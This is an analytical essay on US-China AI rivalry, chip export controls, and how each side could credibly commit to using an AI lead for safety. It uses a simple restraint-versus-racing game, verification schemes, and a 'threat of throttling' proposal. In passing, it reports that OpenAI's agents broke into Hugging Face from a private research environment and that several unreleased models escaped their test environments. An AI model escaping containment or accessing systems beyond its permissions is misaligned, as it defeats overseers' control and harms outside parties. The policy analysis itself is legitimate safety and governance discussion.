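China's latest Five-Year Plan makes the use of AI one of the country's main development strategies, and local governments support rapid development by offering AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Zhou's *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul how it innovates or risk a decline in its power, perhaps even in its leverage over Taiwan. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) calls China's approach "similarly competitive" to America's and says both governments focus on who may have AI models instead of what the models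 do.

China also has safety rules, some older than their American equivalents. It has required companies to register certain algorithms since 2022, and it regulates recommendation systems, deepfakes and generative AI. In September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay, it published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models, and AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted by The News International, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks, and Xi has said that AI must remain under human control.

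It is harder to tell how much these measures restrain frontier developers. Earlier editions of the framework were guidance, not law, and China still has no comprehensive AI law, though Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says that regulators have only this year shifted their attention from AI's output to its actions. She also thinks neither government is ready for a real loss of control. At the Hong Kong forum, Gao accepted limits on systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Applying such limits strictly could affect the most dangerous research without slowing the rest of the industry.

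Evidence about company practice is thinner and mostly unfavourable. By Anthropic's count, few leading Chinese developers had published safety test results as of 2025, and in 2026 outside reviewers gave failing grades to companies including DeepSeek. Companies may do unpublished safety work, but outsiders have little reason to assume they do. No Chinese company has yet had a long lead at the frontier, so nobody has seen how one would use it. The Center for American Progress says Chinese developers compete fiercely with each other, as American ones do, which suggests that a Chinese leader would face similar pressure from domestic rivals.

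So China probably would race, but that doesn't answer the charge that American developers do not use their lead for safety. Whether the charge is true doesn't depend on what Chinese developers would do in their place.

Chinese conduct matters to chip policy because, if Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, a longer American lead may be safer even if nobody slows down. That would support chip controls as a way to keep the US ahead, but not as a way to gain time for alignment. The experts Chen quotes also point out that winning a race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. A misaligned American system could harm Americans even if China would have built a worse one.

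Chinese critics have a similar problem, because they can't easily demand that the United States slow down while their own country's advisers reject slowing down. They can still fairly complain that the United States races while asking others to be careful. But a reader in Washington could take Gao's remarks as proof that restraint would give China the lead.

### How much confidence does restraint need?

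If each country races because it expects the other to, whether it stops depends on how confident it is that the other will stop too. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that, under its assumptions, both countries are better off with mutual restraint than with mutual racing, because the danger and the development costs fall and neither country loses ground to the other. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stops alone falls behind.

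The table gives an invented example of what each outcome is worth to China. The United States is in the same position.

| | The US restrains itself | The US races |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains itself | 3 | 0 |
| China races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability, in China's estimate, that the United States will restrain itself. China can then expect

3p from restraint, and 2p + (1 − p) = p + 1 from racing

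Restraint is the better choice for China when 3p is greater than p + 1, where p is its confidence that the US will also show restraint. That requires p to be above 50%. If racing alone could win a more decisive advantage, worth 2.8 instead of 2, China would need to be about 83% confident. If it were worth more than 3, China would race even if it were certain of US restraint.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. These require each government to have enough confidence that the other is also under some constraint, but they do not require mutual trust.

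### What would show Beijing that the lead is being used for safety?

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be visible, harmful to whoever made it, or impossible. Patell and Guest study how the United States could credibly commit not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They identify two difficulties that apply equally to a promise to use a lead in AI for safety.

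The balance of power may shift, so a penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI has since made much richer and stronger. Decision-makers and their aims also change. Beijing saw this happen when Biden's successor revoked his reporting requirements for AI developers less than fifteen months after Biden imposed them.

A company's own promises are also weak because they don't bind its competitors. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. An official who thinks this way would not be much reassured if Anthropic slowed down while Google and OpenAI carried on.

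Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators, who would help others check whether such promises were kept. But Beijing has little reason to rely on an American group's report about an American company, especially when the company can remove the most informative parts, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment in November. Evaluators from a country both governments trusted would be more convincing, though American companies would be reluctant to show them their research.

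Binding limits would better survive a change of government. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but a law stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. A domestic safety law partly avoids this problem because it also protects Americans, who would have their own reasons to object if Congress weakened it. Beijing could read the law and see whether regulators enforced it. However, a Congress alarmed about China could suspend the law just when the limits began to matter, which weakens it as a signal.

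Checks on large training runs would give Beijing more direct evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war because it fears the Americans will use the system to get far ahead. The two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly, and the monitoring applies mostly to the United States because China has so few chips. In return for accepting this deal, China might also receive older American models or a share of the economic gains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, would have each country check the other's compliance itself, so that neither had to rely on the other's word or on an international agency.

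Such checks can establish that a company has not trained a much larger model, though they may miss improvements that need little compute. They can't establish that its staff are working on alignment. That may not matter much to Beijing, since its main fear is presumably that the United States will pull away, but it matters a great deal to an advocate of buying time, because a company could pass every inspection and leave its alignment problems unsolved.

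The checks would also have to cover work inside the companies. Chatham House points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a private research environment, before there was any chance to audit the model. Tests before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

Countries can tolerate inspections more easily if cheating takes a long time to produce an advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if the lead a cheater would need to win outright is long enough. Equals have less time to respond to a secret advance than a leader whose rival is far behind. Equality might make China more willing to sign an agreement, but it could make the agreement less secure.

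The remaining option is to give China access to more chips as both countries comply with a safety deal. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) argue that export rules should protect the American advantage in total compute, whereas current rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind. Although they don't propose a safety deal, a limit on total compute could support one because officials could raise it gradually. Washington might allow slightly more chips each time inspectors confirmed that neither country had started a forbidden training run. If China then cheated, the United States would have given up only the latest increase.

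This would give China a reason to comply that it lacks under permanent controls. It would also use up the time gained by the controls, since every additional chip would help Chinese developers catch up. Losing that time is reasonable if China is slowing down too, but not if inspectors are missing violations because they are looking in the wrong place. China also may not want the chips badly enough to comply, given that it restricted imports of the H20 and at first blocked the H200.

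None of these measures has to convince Beijing completely. Patell and Guest observe that an adversary may need only somewhat more confidence, and only until its own position improves. In the invented game, China's best choice would change if evidence raised its estimate of the chance of American restraint from 40% to 60%.

### Salib and Goldstein's threat

In October 2026 Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, proposed a less friendly way to get a deal. Shortly before, American AI executives had called for a slowdown and several unreleased models had escaped their test environments. They argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual one and be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get it. China would escape throttling by agreeing to slow down alongside the United States.

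This differs from existing chip controls because the pressure would depend on what China did. In the game, suppose that throttling lowers China's payoff by 0.5 when it races and has no effect when it restrains itself. Racing is then worth p + 0.5, and China needs to be only 25% confident of American restraint, instead of 50%, for restraint to be its better choice. If the same penalty applies whatever China does, it lowers the value of both choices equally, and the threshold stays at 50%. Controls that stay in place regardless of Chinese behaviour may slow China down, but they give it no reason to choose restraint.

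China's decision depends on the terms of a deal as well as the threat. Suppose a deal would fix China in second place, making mutual restraint worth only 1.5 to China. Without a threat, China would refuse even if it were certain that the United States would comply. With the same threat as before, China would be indifferent if it were certain of US compliance and would otherwise refuse. The example supports Salib and Goldstein's recommendation to combine pressure with terms that China could accept.

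For the threat to work, China must also expect Washington to carry out the throttling if talks fail and to give it up if they succeed. China has reason to doubt that Washington would give it up, since American officials have justified chip controls by military advantage, which would remain a reason to keep them after a safety deal. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to tough controls, so Beijing may also doubt that Washington would carry out the throttling if talks fail.

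Thorbecke would keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, because she thinks existential risks can't become bargaining chips. She would consider the talks a success if each country could see what the other feared from AI and how the other was responding. This approach avoids confirming Beijing's suspicion that safety is a cover for containment. But knowing this about each other doesn't by itself give either country a reason to slow down, and a government that sees its rival racing may race harder.

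Chinese reactions suggest that Salib and Goldstein are right about second place. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years narrowing the gap. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, asks whether the two powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into "domination or permanent confrontation". Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American opinion piece, reports a more pointed reaction. When its author told a counterpart in Beijing how long the United States and the Soviet Union took to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

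Lee had asked what cooperation on frontier safety looks like while the US restricts China's access to frontier compute. The Hong Kong panellists gave a modest answer. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report to each other. They could do that with every chip control in place, because neither would lose any capability.

If the US and China slowed down together, both would give up capability, and China would want to know where it stood when the slowdown ended. Amodei answers that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". Washington could offer China a chance to catch up during the slowdown, but that would give away the lead the controls were meant to protect. If both countries really had slowed down, American developers would not need that lead as much to work safely.
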